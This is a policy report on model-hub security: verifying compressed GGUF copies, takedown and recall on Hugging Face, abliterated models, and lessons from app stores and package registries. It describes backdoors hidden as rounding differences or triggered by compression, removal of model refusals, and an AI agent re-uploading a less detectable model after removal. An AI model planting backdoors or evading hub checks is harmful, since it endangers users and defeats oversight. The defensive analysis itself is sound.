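A compressed GGUF copy often comes from someone other than the original developer. Compression changes almost every byte of the weights, so the copy has a different hash and the original signature doesn't cover it. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature only shows who made it, not whether they added a backdoor during compression.

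To prove that a compressed copy is faithful, someone else has to compress the original again and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained suitable files. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the compression) seemed to be available. But none of the 198 fully recorded the software environment, which is also needed to repeat the compression, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it.

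Small differences in the environment matter because of rounding. To calculate a × b + c, some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once at the end. The compression program tries many scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales have nearly the same error, the difference in rounding can change which one the program keeps, and therefore which bytes it stores.

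Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of the eight files from four Qwen repositories on an ordinary PC processor after supplying two missing details: the compiler setting that controls this rounding and the publisher's choice of precision for each part of the model. The eighth file had been made with an older version of the software. They also needed the original calibration file, because recalculating it from the same text gave slightly different numbers.

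Accepting a copy that is close but not identical to the original would be risky. Liu and Tsai found that tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from harmless rounding differences. If the same share held for a model with 7 billion parameters, an attacker could alter 14 million of them. Their statistical check also missed a small, targeted edit.

Making compressed files exactly reproducible would require only modest changes. Liu and Tsai recommend a signed record of the original weights, calibration file, settings and software environment. Fixing the rounding setting made the output identical on both kinds of processor they compared, and the effect on quality was too small to measure reliably. A hub could offer to compress popular models itself, or repeat an uploader's compression on its own isolated machines and label the file as a verified copy. It wouldn't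 have to reject other GGUF files, which may use unusual methods for good reasons.

Repeating the compression shows that the copy is faithful to its source, so it would catch a backdoor added between the two but not one already in the source. Liu and Tsai also point to a known attack in which the full-size model is trained so that ordinary compression triggers harmful behaviour. Repeating the compression would reproduce that behaviour exactly, so a hub that tests a popular model for backdoors should also test the compressed versions that people run.

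## Warnings, takedown and recall

Scanning, testing weights and checking provenance protect users only if the hub acts on the results. It can put a warning on a tampered model, stop people from downloading it, or recall it by contacting people who already have a copy. Hugging Face has rules for warnings and removals, but the measures listed in its content policy don't include notifying people who have already downloaded a model.

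### From a report to a decision

Anyone can report a Hugging Face repository from a menu on its page. According to the company's *Moderation*, the person chooses a reason and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. The reasons are an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" and "other", so someone reporting password-stealing code has to choose "other". A public report warns visitors immediately, but it also warns the attacker, who can swap in clean files before anyone saves the evidence. In 2025 the company's head of communications told Transformer, for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that people could also report privately by emailing Hugging Face's safety address.

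Staff then have to decide which reports are urgent. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, has published extracts from Hugging Face's policy. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* shows that the policy bans malicious code and content designed to gain unauthorised access. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", but "immediate" is not defined in hours. *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* finds no advance notice period and no timetable for resolving complaints.

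Some reports take minutes to check. If a researcher identifies a program attached to the end of a GGUF file, staff can look at that part of the file. A claim that a model gives bad advice after a secret phrase could take specialists days to check. Quarantine, which blocks downloads of a model while staff review it, is useful in both cases, but the longer review in the second case harms an innocent uploader more. Hugging Face can disable access to an upload, though its policy describes doing so after it reviews a report.

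If the report is correct, Hugging Face can tag the model, stop ranking it, remove it, suspend the account, or ask the uploader to change the files. Taking the fake Privacy Filter out of the rankings would have kept it off the trending list, but programs that requested it by name would still have received it. Asking the uploader to change the files makes sense if a careless maintainer has published a risky pickle file, but it is useless if the uploader is the attacker. If an attacker has stolen a maintainer's account, the hub needs to contact the real owner at an address the attacker doesn't control.

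The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* explains that EU law requires hosts to give uploaders clear and specific reasons for a removal and to name the law or term of service behind it. But a very detailed explanation can help an attacker, and the AI agent described earlier returned with a less detectable model in only five hours. A hub can state that a template contained instructions for agents to run an outside script, without revealing how the hub found the template.

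ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* says an uploader who disputes a removal can complain to Hugging Face's legal address. Users in the EU can then go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, and ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right* quotes Hugging Face's commitment to take part "in good faith". The policy doesn't offer this second step to users outside the EU. A wrongful removal can break every program that downloads the model, so ConductAtlas advises organisations to keep local copies of what they publish on the hub.

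Outsiders can't judge this process from the rules alone, and Hugging Face's moderation page gives no figures for reports, removals or response times. EU law requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). A total for all removals would be a poor measure of tampering, since it could consist mostly of spam. The useful figures would be the number of reports of tampered models, the median time to quarantine, and the share of removals that the hub later reversed.

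### What warnings achieve

A hub can leave a suspicious model online and put a warning on its page. In 2024, *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reported that Hugging Face flagged most potential problems without removing the model. A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken removal, so warnings suit scanners with many false alarms. But a warning works only if people see it before they use the model.

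The study by Nguyen and colleagues, published in October 2026, suggests that many developers never do. It starts with the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as vulnerable in January 2026. The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained any of the names. They then used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and applications on its hosting service, Spaces, that referred to the flagged models.

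| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

These models are vulnerable but not necessarily malicious. The most referenced one, with 976 references, belongs to Hugging Face and is used for automated software tests. The next most common, apart from test models, is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, flagged because its pickle file could run code when loaded. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 applications on Spaces. A developer who uses it may have read the warning and reasonably decided that the model was fine. Some of the references may also be in code that nobody runs.

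Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare usage before and after the warnings appeared, so their study can't show how many people the warnings deterred. The 22.1% isn't a failure rate, because many of the other models may never have had users outside the hub.

Nguyen and colleagues traced each model's name through the projects' Python programs to the code that downloaded or loaded the model. Some programs checked whether a copy was already on the disk, or which model the user had chosen, but none of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's origin or hash. The researchers also examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter for its particular flaw. In 553 of them, the program either used a function that had no safeguard or left the safeguard off.

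When a program downloads a model, it requests the model by name and receives the files without showing the developer any warning posted on the model's web page. The developer may have last visited that page a year before the warning appeared. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend showing warnings in the download software and requiring explicit approval before a flagged model loads. They also found that many frameworks rely on the same few Hugging Face download functions, so a change to those functions could reach most users.

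If the software showed every existing warning, developers would soon turn them off. A hub could interrupt downloads only for confirmed malware and mention weaker concerns in a log or a weekly email.

### Copies that outlive a takedown

Removing a repository stops new downloads from that address but doesn't delete the copies already on people's computers or in company servers and caches. When Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k models, copies that people had already downloaded still contained the trojan.

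Copies also move between platforms. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, announced a ban on models that depict real people after pressure from payment processors, and gave uploaders a short period before removal. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on the chat service Discord to archive the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. These weren't tampered models, and few people would work that hard to save a trojan, but the episode shows that advance notice can give users time to copy models elsewhere. With malware, a hub should disable the file first and explain afterwards.

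Some copies of a model have no host that could take them down. 0dev's *Torrenting emerges as a legal decentralized alternative for downloading AI models* describes a service that offers Hugging Face models over BitTorrent, which lets users send each other pieces of a file. Hugging Face acts as one source for the file, but once enough users have complete copies, they can keep sharing it after Hugging Face deletes the original.

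Derivatives are harder to judge than copies, because what they inherit depends on the kind of tampering. Malware in a pickle file usually runs when someone loads the original model, and is then lost when the fine-tuning software writes the new weights to a fresh file. Custom Python files and chat templates often carry over unchanged. A trained-in backdoor can also survive, since further training doesn't reliably remove it. So a hub that takes down a backdoored model has a reason to test the model's derivatives, but not to delete them all.

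Derivatives are hard to find if uploaders haven't declared the base model. A hub could adapt the method that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes for finding uncensored models. The method uses metadata to build a graph of models and datasets on Hugging Face, with links for fine-tuning, merging, compression and shared training data. A neural network then spreads labels from a few known models to the rest. Starting from a backdoored model, a hub could use such a graph to list likely relatives to test.

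### What a recall would need

A car maker can recall a car because it has a record of the buyer. Hugging Face lets people download most public models without an account, so it often doesn't know whom to warn. The exceptions are gated models, which users can download only after logging in and accepting conditions.

A hub could require an account for every download and record which account received which version. It could then email everyone who downloaded a tampered file. But the record would be sensitive, because it would show what a company was building, or that a particular person had downloaded a model for sexual role-play. A court could order the hub to hand it over, and an intruder like the one in July could steal it. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the record would also show Nvidia which models its customers and competitors use.

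The hub could reduce the loss of privacy by keeping records only for people who had already logged in, using them only for safety notices, and deleting them after 90 days. That would have been long enough for the fake Qwen2 campaign, which began in September and was still running at the end of October. It might be too short for a trained-in backdoor, which could go unnoticed for a year.

A shared list of hashes would reach more people and reveal less about them:

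1. A hub that confirms a tampered file adds its hash to a signed public list, with the reason and the date.
2. Other hubs compare the list with the files they store, and quarantine any match.
3. The software on users' computers downloads the whole list regularly and compares it with the models stored there.
4. If a file matches, the software warns the user and refuses to load it.

The third step takes place on the user's computer, so the hub never learns who has the file. The list would be small, since 100,000 hashes of a common 32-byte type take up 3.2 megabytes. With such a list, Ollama could have blocked its copy of the timdedid model as soon as Hugging Face confirmed the original.

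An attacker can evade the hash list in seconds by changing one byte of the file, although people who downloaded the earlier version would still receive the warning. Hashing only the weights would catch copies with a rewritten template. But if the attacker had changed only the template, that hash would also match the untampered original.

Mistakes would also spread, so a wrong entry could make a harmless model disappear from several hubs and stop working on thousands of computers in one day. Each entry should therefore include who added it and on what evidence, and there has to be a quick way to withdraw it. Whoever controls the list can also disable models on other people's machines, a power that governments or rights holders might want to use for other purposes. If the list is public and keeps its old entries, outsiders can at least see when that happens.

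Blocking by default is easier to defend for a file that steals passwords than for an old pickle file that merely could run code. Users should be able to override a block, because researchers need to open malicious files. The choice is harder when a program is already running in a hospital or a factory, because stopping it suddenly could do more harm than a weakness nobody has exploited.

The platform's notice has to explain what users should do, which depends on the attack. Someone who only loaded a Mir2k model needs different advice from someone who ran the command in its answers. According to Cornelißen, the trojan marks its own process as critical to the system, so ending it crashes Windows, and a scheduled task restarts the trojan every ten minutes. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the computer, changing passwords from a clean device, and reinstalling the system after saving the evidence.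 If the notice read only "this model has been removed", people might delete the file and believe they were safe.

### Deadlines and wrongful removals

Two American takedown laws give some idea of what happens when hosts must act on complaints. Under one, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host keeps its protection from liability only if it removes material "expeditiously" after a valid notice. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and on Hugging Face the complainant then has 14 US business days to take legal action.

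Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's web search. About 4% of the requests targeted material that clearly didn't match the copyrighted work. Another 28% raised doubts about their validity, for example because the use might have been lawful. A doubtful request isn't necessarily wrong. Most of these requests also came from automated systems that search for pirated films and music, so the proportions may differ for reports of tampered models. However, hosts interviewed for the study described removing material they had doubts about to avoid liability. They also received very few counter-notices.

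Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can penalise platforms that fail to comply. The act protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith and doesn't require them to offer the uploader an appeal, so a cautious platform has reason to remove an image before checking whether it is lawful.

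A 48-hour removal limit is easier to justify for intimate images, where each additional hour can seriously harm an identifiable person and removing a lawful picture usually does less harm. Malware also does harm quickly, and staff can often confirm it from the file. The limit would be generous for malware, since Hugging Face disabled the Malspark models within about a day. For a suspected trained-in backdoor, the same limit would mostly lead the hub to remove models without a proper test, because it could neither confirm the claim nor safely ignore it.

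The hub should have a short deadline to quarantine a file when a report contains evidence that staff can check, and longer to make a final decision. The quarantine should expire if the hub doesn't decide. Otherwise a competitor could take a model offline for weeks with a single false report, perhaps on the day of its release. It is reasonable to require reporters to identify the exact version, the file and what they saw it do, but requiring proof of the attacker's intent would exclude nearly every honest report.

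### Security researchers' test models

Many malicious files on Hugging Face appear to be tests, including most of the 41 that ModelShield found. Hugging Face bans content that attempts to transmit malicious code, and read literally, the ban covers these files. But removing them all would make it harder for researchers to show that a scanner has a gap, and for the scanner's maker to confirm that the gap is closed.

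In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024) is more concerned with the hub features that lead people to run malicious files than with whether such files exist. The researcher had used malicious models in authorised attacks on companies and in bug bounty work, and was helped most by how easy it was to set up an organisation in another company's name. A test file that might never be run if posted from an obscure account could reach a bank's own engineers if posted under the bank's name.

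GitHub has a comparable rule for security research that could also serve attackers. It restricts such material only in rare cases, temporarily where feasible, and contacts the owners where possible. It recommends but doesn't require that owners describe the potentially harmful content in a disclaimer.

A disclaimer alone isn't enough on a model hub, because an attacker can write one too. The file's behaviour is better evidence. A payload only has to print a message or create an empty file to prove that a scanner missed it. One that connects to an outside server or reads saved passwords puts whoever loads it at risk, whatever the uploader intended. A hub could allow harmless payloads in gated, clearly described repositories and keep them out of search results. Researchers who need an unlabelled or more realistic test could arrange it with the hub beforehand, as Digregorio and colleagues did.

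### The dispute over openly modified models

The hub staff who handle complaints about tampered models also have to decide on complaints about openly modified models, which don't count as tampered. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026.

In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a capable open model, that a user called Audnai had modified. Audnai had described it in the title as abliterated "for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed online behind a form, with the claim that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another developer's version also stayed online. The developer described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had produced working ransomware and programs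 that record keystrokes. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. A model that has only had its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for that, which may explain why many remain online, but not why the version advertised with ransomware does. If Hugging Face judges models by their titles, uploaders can keep the same weights online by choosing a less explicit name.

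George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic" because they give anyone access to advanced capabilities without safeguards. Anthropic's tests partly support his concern. In September GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks distributing the finished models to everyone is a different matter.

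Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a free tool that removes a model's refusals. Weidmann regards refusals as censorship and thinks removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports Weidmann's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, doubts that these benefits outweigh the risks, particularly because developers lose control of a model once they release it.

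Nobody in this dispute has good figures on who downloads the models or what they do with them, so Weidmann's claim about demand is hard to check. Heretic limits what removal can achieve, since anyone with the original weights and a suitable computer can use it to make another copy. Removal would mainly affect people who lack the skill or the hardware. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to establish how abliteration works, feels torn and would like a middle way that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards.

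A hub has reason to check early for tampering in models advertised as having their refusals removed, since all five of Malspark's malicious models were advertised this way. Cornelißen notes that such versions often don't come from the original developer, so their users have to trust whoever made the change. The hub can check the files without taking a position on what the model should answer.

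## How well app-store vetting has worked

Apple and Google check other people's software before distributing it to billions of phones. A large study of Android phones in 2019 found that Google's store had a much lower rate of unwanted apps than most others, but was still the source of most unwanted installs because nearly everyone used it. Both companies also control the phones' operating systems, which gives them powers that model hubs don't have.

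### How the two stores check apps

A developer first has to apply for an account, which the store can refuse. Apple turned down more than 138,000 enrolments in 2025, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). The developer then submits the app for review. Apple's *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment required by EU law, states that automated systems and trained reviewers both examine every app and every update before release. Apple also monitors apps after release and can remove them from the store.

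Google relies more on automation. It runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes on Google Play and rechecks apps after release. Its human reviewers use generative AI to find complex malicious patterns, but Google doesn't claim that a person looks at every app.

Both companies also run checks on the phone itself. Android's built-in scanner, Play Protect, examines apps from any source and can warn the user or block the app. It can also remove malicious apps already installed, according to heise's *F-Droid*. If someone tries to install an app from a browser or messaging service, Play Protect can block it if it asks for permissions that fraudsters often abuse. In 2025 it stopped 266 million such attempts, involving 872,000 different apps. Users can't switch Play Protect off during a phone call, because scammers talk their victims through doing so. Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts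 in a single month to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside its store and approved alternatives.

### What the yearly figures count

Apple and Google both publish how much they block. The Apple figures below come from its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Google's 2024 totals come from TechSpot's *AI-powered defenses help Google shield Android users*, and its 2023 totals come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

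| Store and year | Blocked before release | Developer accounts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play, 2023 | 2.28 million apps | 333,000 |
| Google Play, 2024 | 2.36 million apps | 158,000 |
| Google Play, 2025 | 1.75 million apps | 80,000 |
| Apple App Store, 2025 | 2.09 million submissions | 193,035 |

Google's numbers may have fallen because its defences discourage attackers, as Google believes, or because attackers have become better at getting past the checks. Apple's total isn't comparable with Google's, because a developer can submit the same app several times. Most of Apple's rejections also had little to do with malware. Apple most often cited performance (1,354,418 submissions), a category that includes apps that crash or are unfinished. It cited its safety rules for 151,159 submissions. Apple later approved 387,087 of the submissions it had rejected.

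Judging a store's vetting requires knowing how many malicious apps got through as well as how many were blocked. Suppose one store receives 1,000 malicious apps and blocks 900, while another receives 100 and blocks 95. The first can advertise far more blocked apps, but its detection rate is lower (90% versus 95%) and it let through 100 malicious apps instead of five.

Apple publishes a partial count of the fraudulent apps that got through its review. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or tools, such as puzzles or calculators, and then changed to commit financial fraud. iClarified's *Apple Blocked $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent App Store Transactions in 2025* (2026) names Freecash as one app recently removed for this tactic, and one lawsuit against Apple concerns a fraudulent wallet app. In total, Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud of any kind. All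 of them had been in the store, although some may have had hardly any users. Apple doesn't report how many people downloaded them or how long they stayed available, and it can only count the ones it found. Google's account of 2025 has no comparable figure for Google Play.

Apple also reports how often it reverses its decisions, a figure missing from Hugging Face's moderation page. Developers appealed against 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It reinstated 499 of the 10,127 closed accounts whose owners appealed. Apple says it reversed so few decisions because most of these cases involved fraud or illegality. But Apple is judging its own decisions, so the low rate could also mean that it seldom reconsiders them.

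### What a study of 12 million phones found

Outsiders can estimate what gets past app-store vetting by looking at the apps on people's phones. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, used a security company's records from 12 million of its customers' Android devices between June and September 2019. The records showed which apps were on each phone and, for many, which program had installed them, so the researchers could trace an app to Google Play, another app market, a browser or some other source.

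They called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. The term covers malware as well as nuisances such as aggressive advertising. By this measure, 18.3% of the phones encountered at least one unwanted app in the four months. The figure ranged from 10% to 24%, depending on how many engines had to flag an app.

| Where the app came from | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of its app files that were unwanted |
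|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app markets | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and copies from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Software from the phone's maker or network | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

In the last column, other markets were about five times as risky as Google Play. The gap is smaller when each install is counted separately. Google Play accounted for 67.5% of unwanted installs and 87.2% of all installs, a ratio of 0.77. Other markets accounted for 10.4% of unwanted installs and 5.7% of all installs, a ratio of 1.82, so an install from one of them was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play.

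Vetting probably explains only part of this difference, since people who use other markets may be looking for riskier apps. Rates also varied widely among the other markets. Huawei's was 11.7% and the Iranian market Bazaar's was 10.5%, but Amazon's (0.7%) and Vivo's (0.9%) were close to Google's, so smaller stores can evidently do well. The absolute rates are less certain than the comparison. Kotzias and colleagues had VirusTotal reports for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless, which makes their rates too low. Antivirus engines also sometimes flag harmless apps that disguise their code, and this partly offsets the undercount.

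The most widespread malware family, Necro, was on about 680,000 of the phones. Other researchers had found it inside popular apps on Google Play, including the document scanner CamScanner, whose developers blamed an advertising component from another company. Checking the developers' identity would not have helped, because they were genuine and had unknowingly distributed someone else's malware.

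These numbers are seven years old, and Google has changed its checks since then. More recently, Google has claimed that malware is 90 times more common in apps from outside its official store than in apps on Google Play, according to daily.dev's *Android developer verification rolling out to all developers*. This doesn't show that the gap has grown from five times to 90, because Google's figure is for malware, while the 2019 study included nuisance apps and compared individual sources. Google also used its figure to argue for a new rule about apps from outside its store.

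### Checking developers' identities

Under that rule, Android developers have to verify their identity with Google and register each app's identifier, even if they never use Google Play. A service that Google has been installing on most Android phones since June 2026 checks whether an app is registered when someone tries to install it.

Google (2025) announced that from September 2026, every app installed on a certified Android device in the first four countries would have to come from a verified developer. The version that took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand was milder. The first stage applies only to apps from seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, according to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026). People can still install unregistered apps through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, as Keverenge (2026) explains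 in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. The procedure includes a 24-hour wait, according to Simons (2026) in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. Developers can also install such apps from a computer with a tool called adb.

The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with the same seven stores and will extend to all other sources over several months. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs. Because that figure counts installs, many little-used apps could still be unregistered. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing a government ID.

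Google argues that verification stops banned attackers from returning under new names. The 2019 study gives this some support. Kotzias and colleagues found that one company responsible for unwanted apps had spread its products over at least six developer accounts on Google Play, so that some could remain if Google removed others. They also found 1.8 million phones with apps signed with the Android project's public test keys, which anyone can use. Some of these apps had the identifiers of WhatsApp and Minecraft. A fake becomes harder to install if the real developers have registered those identifiers.

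But the six accounts had different names, and several apparently belonged to separate companies, so checking each company's papers might not have revealed the connection. Apple requires developers to enrol, yet it closed 193,035 accounts in 2025, so a lot of fraud evidently gets past registration. Google's rule has been in force for only about two months, which is too short a time to judge its effect.

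Open-source developers have objected since Google announced the rule. The campaign Keep Android Open complains that developers will have to pay Google, accept its terms, show government identification, supply evidence of their private signing key and list all their current and future app identifiers. According to heise, F-Droid, a free repository of open-source apps, warned that the rule would end the project. F-Droid can't force volunteers to register with Google and doesn't believe it has the right to register their apps for them. It also points out that malware has repeatedly turned up on Google Play and that Play Protect already guards against malicious apps from elsewhere. The digital rights group EFF questions why Google needs to see a developer's driving licence to judge whether an app is safe, and objects to a database of almost every Android developer.

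Google has answered some of these objections with the installation procedure, the hobbyist accounts and a guide to registering apps on open-source repositories. The remaining disagreement is largely about Google's power over app distribution. A developer who doesn't want to deal with Google can still reach experienced users who will accept a day's delay, but probably not many others.

### The British code of practice

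Britain has written down what an app store should do. The UK government's *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023) asks operators, among other things, to:

- check the security of every app and every update before approving it, and publish an outline of the checks;
- give users and researchers a way to report malicious apps;
- make an app unavailable within 48 hours of verifying that it is clearly malicious, and start a proportionate review of the same developer's other apps;
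- tell the developer, who then has seven days to appeal;
- tell the app's users that it has gone, and how to remove it from their devices, within 30 days.

The 48-hour limit is less demanding than it sounds because it starts only once the operator has verified the problem, so an operator could investigate for three weeks and still comply. Thirty days is also a long time to leave a password-stealing app on someone's phone without telling them. The rule on appeals is more careful because it avoids frightening users about an app that may be harmless. If the developer disputes a removal and the operator hasn't found the app malicious, the operator waits for the outcome before notifying users.

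The code is voluntary. SCL's *UK government announces new rules for apps to boost consumer security* reports that the government didn't expect regulators to monitor it beyond their existing legal duties and left the responsible department to research adherence. In May 2023 the department asked operators to report on their progress. The operators had implemented some provisions, but several described obstacles or found provisions unclear. The government revised the code, extended the deadline to June 2024 and promised to review adherence afterwards and advise the minister on next steps.

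Evidence about developers is easier to find than evidence about the stores. *App developer survey* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers 600 developers questioned in late 2023. Only 16% had heard of the code, a year after its publication. For some of its principles, more than 80% said that all their apps already complied, while for others 50% to 60% said so. These figures are self-reported, and many developers may have followed good practice for reasons unrelated to the code. Some said they paid more attention to the stores' own rules, because a store can refuse to publish their app.

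The UK government's list of documents on this policy, *App security and privacy* (2022), was last updated in December 2024 and includes no review of whether stores comply. Ministers don't appear to have made the code binding either, as *UK-Australia app cyber security* (2025), a joint statement from October, still calls it voluntary. Australia has based its own voluntary code on the British one, and the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *App code of practice* reports that most respondents to its consultation preferred a voluntary code.

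Britain has obtained firmer promises through competition policy. Apple has committed to giving the country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, figures on how Apple reviews British developers' apps, and to publishing them from then on. The figures could help outsiders judge how Apple treats developers, but they might not show how much malware it misses.

### Which conditions carry over to model hubs

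The stores' strongest powers depend on controlling the device. Google can install a verification service on most Android phones and use Play Protect to disable an app that has already spread. A model hub has no such access to its users' computers. Hugging Face comes closest, because it could build warnings and blocks into its loading library and llama.cpp, but users can switch to other software or change the code much more easily than phone owners can avoid the maker's controls.

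Many people would not want a hub to have that much control, since the power to remove malware quickly can be used on anything else a store carries. Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 because governments demanded it, including 1,213 in Russia, though it withdraws such apps only in the country concerned.

Apps are also more uniform than models. Every Android app comes in the same kind of package, with a file that lists its permissions, and the operating system keeps apps separate from one another. If a calculator app lists access to text messages, a reviewer has an obvious reason to investigate. Models come in dozens of formats, and the custom Python code in some repositories runs with all the user's privileges without having to declare them. A hub could get some of the same benefit by restricting most uploads to safetensors and GGUF.

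Apple's example suggests that the main constraint on reviewing models manually is money, not the number of uploads. Siddiq and colleagues considered manual review impractical for Hugging Face, which receives thousands of new models a day, but Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or nearly 25,000 a day, with a person involved each time. Apple and Google earn commissions from many app sales, and developers usually pay to register. Most people who publish models on a hub give them away, so a fee could drive many of them out, and the hub would need other income to pay reviewers.

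Reviewers would also learn less from testing a model than from testing an app. They can open a calculator app and see whether it works, but a backdoored chatbot will answer normally unless they happen to enter its trigger. Even with apps, Apple's review passed tens of thousands that later became fraudulent. Human reviewers of models would be most useful for reading scripts, templates and the claims on model cards.

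Identity checks are technically easy for a model hub to copy, but they would probably exclude more honest people there than on Google Play, because many respected uploaders use pseudonyms. Google's exemption for hobbyists would also be awkward to copy. A hub can't limit an unverified uploader to 50 users if anyone can download the model without an account, so it would have to require a login for those models.

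A hub can copy some of the stores' other measures without controlling anyone's computer. It can check every update as strictly as the original upload, as Apple does. When it confirms that one upload is malicious, it can examine everything else from the same account, as the British code recommends. It also controls its own search results and rankings. Apple kept nearly 7,800 deceptive apps out of its search results in 2025 and about 11,500 out of its charts. A hub could have a person inspect each repository's code before adding it to the trending list, which would mean reviewing perhaps a few dozen repositories a day. Anyone who read the script in the fake Privacy Filter would have had a good chance of noticing that it fetched another program.

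## How well package registries have coped with malicious uploads

Package registries resemble model hubs more closely than app stores do. Programmers use them to share packages, bundles of code that other people build into their own software. The best-known registries are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, the Python Package Index. Both are free, anyone can open an account and publish, and nobody reads most packages before they are published. Automated tools download packages by name, as programs do with models on Hugging Face.

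GitHub, which runs npm, says npm handles more than 30,000 packages a day. PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects for the year and an average of 81,000 requests a second.

Malware spreads faster through packages than through models, because most packages depend on others and the installer fetches those too. One malicious package can reach thousands of projects whose developers have never heard of it. Registries have an easier job than model hosts in one respect, because a package is mostly readable code and has no weights that could hide a backdoor.

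### From months to hours, with exceptions

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019 on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. The median package was available for 67 days before anyone publicly reported it, but a few lasted much longer, up to 1,216 days, which raised the average to 209. The attacker had imitated an existing package's name in 61% of cases, and 56% of the packages ran their malicious code during installation. The sample omits packages nobody had noticed, and the researchers could obtain the code of only 174 of the 469 malicious packages they knew of.

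The number of malicious uploads is now much larger. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reports that the security company Sonatype counted more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025, most of them on npm. One account published over 150,000 in a few days, so the total is a poor measure of how many attackers there were.

Registries also respond much faster. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. But PyPI measures these times from the report, and an attacker may have uploaded the package long before. *CHASE* (2026) cites a PyPI package that stole login keys for Amazon's cloud from March 2021 until November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads.

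npm has had similar cases. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Some of them had no security advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026), so a tool that relied on advisories would not have warned anyone. Registries can now remove a conspicuous attack within hours, but a quiet one can still last for years.

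### Reports from outsiders

Package registries depend on outsiders for much of their detection of malicious uploads. *MalGuard* (2025) checked all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. Its detector flagged 144, and manual review confirmed 113 of them as malicious, or about one upload in 570. Most of the false alarms were harmless test demos. PyPI removed 109 of the malicious packages after the researchers reported them.

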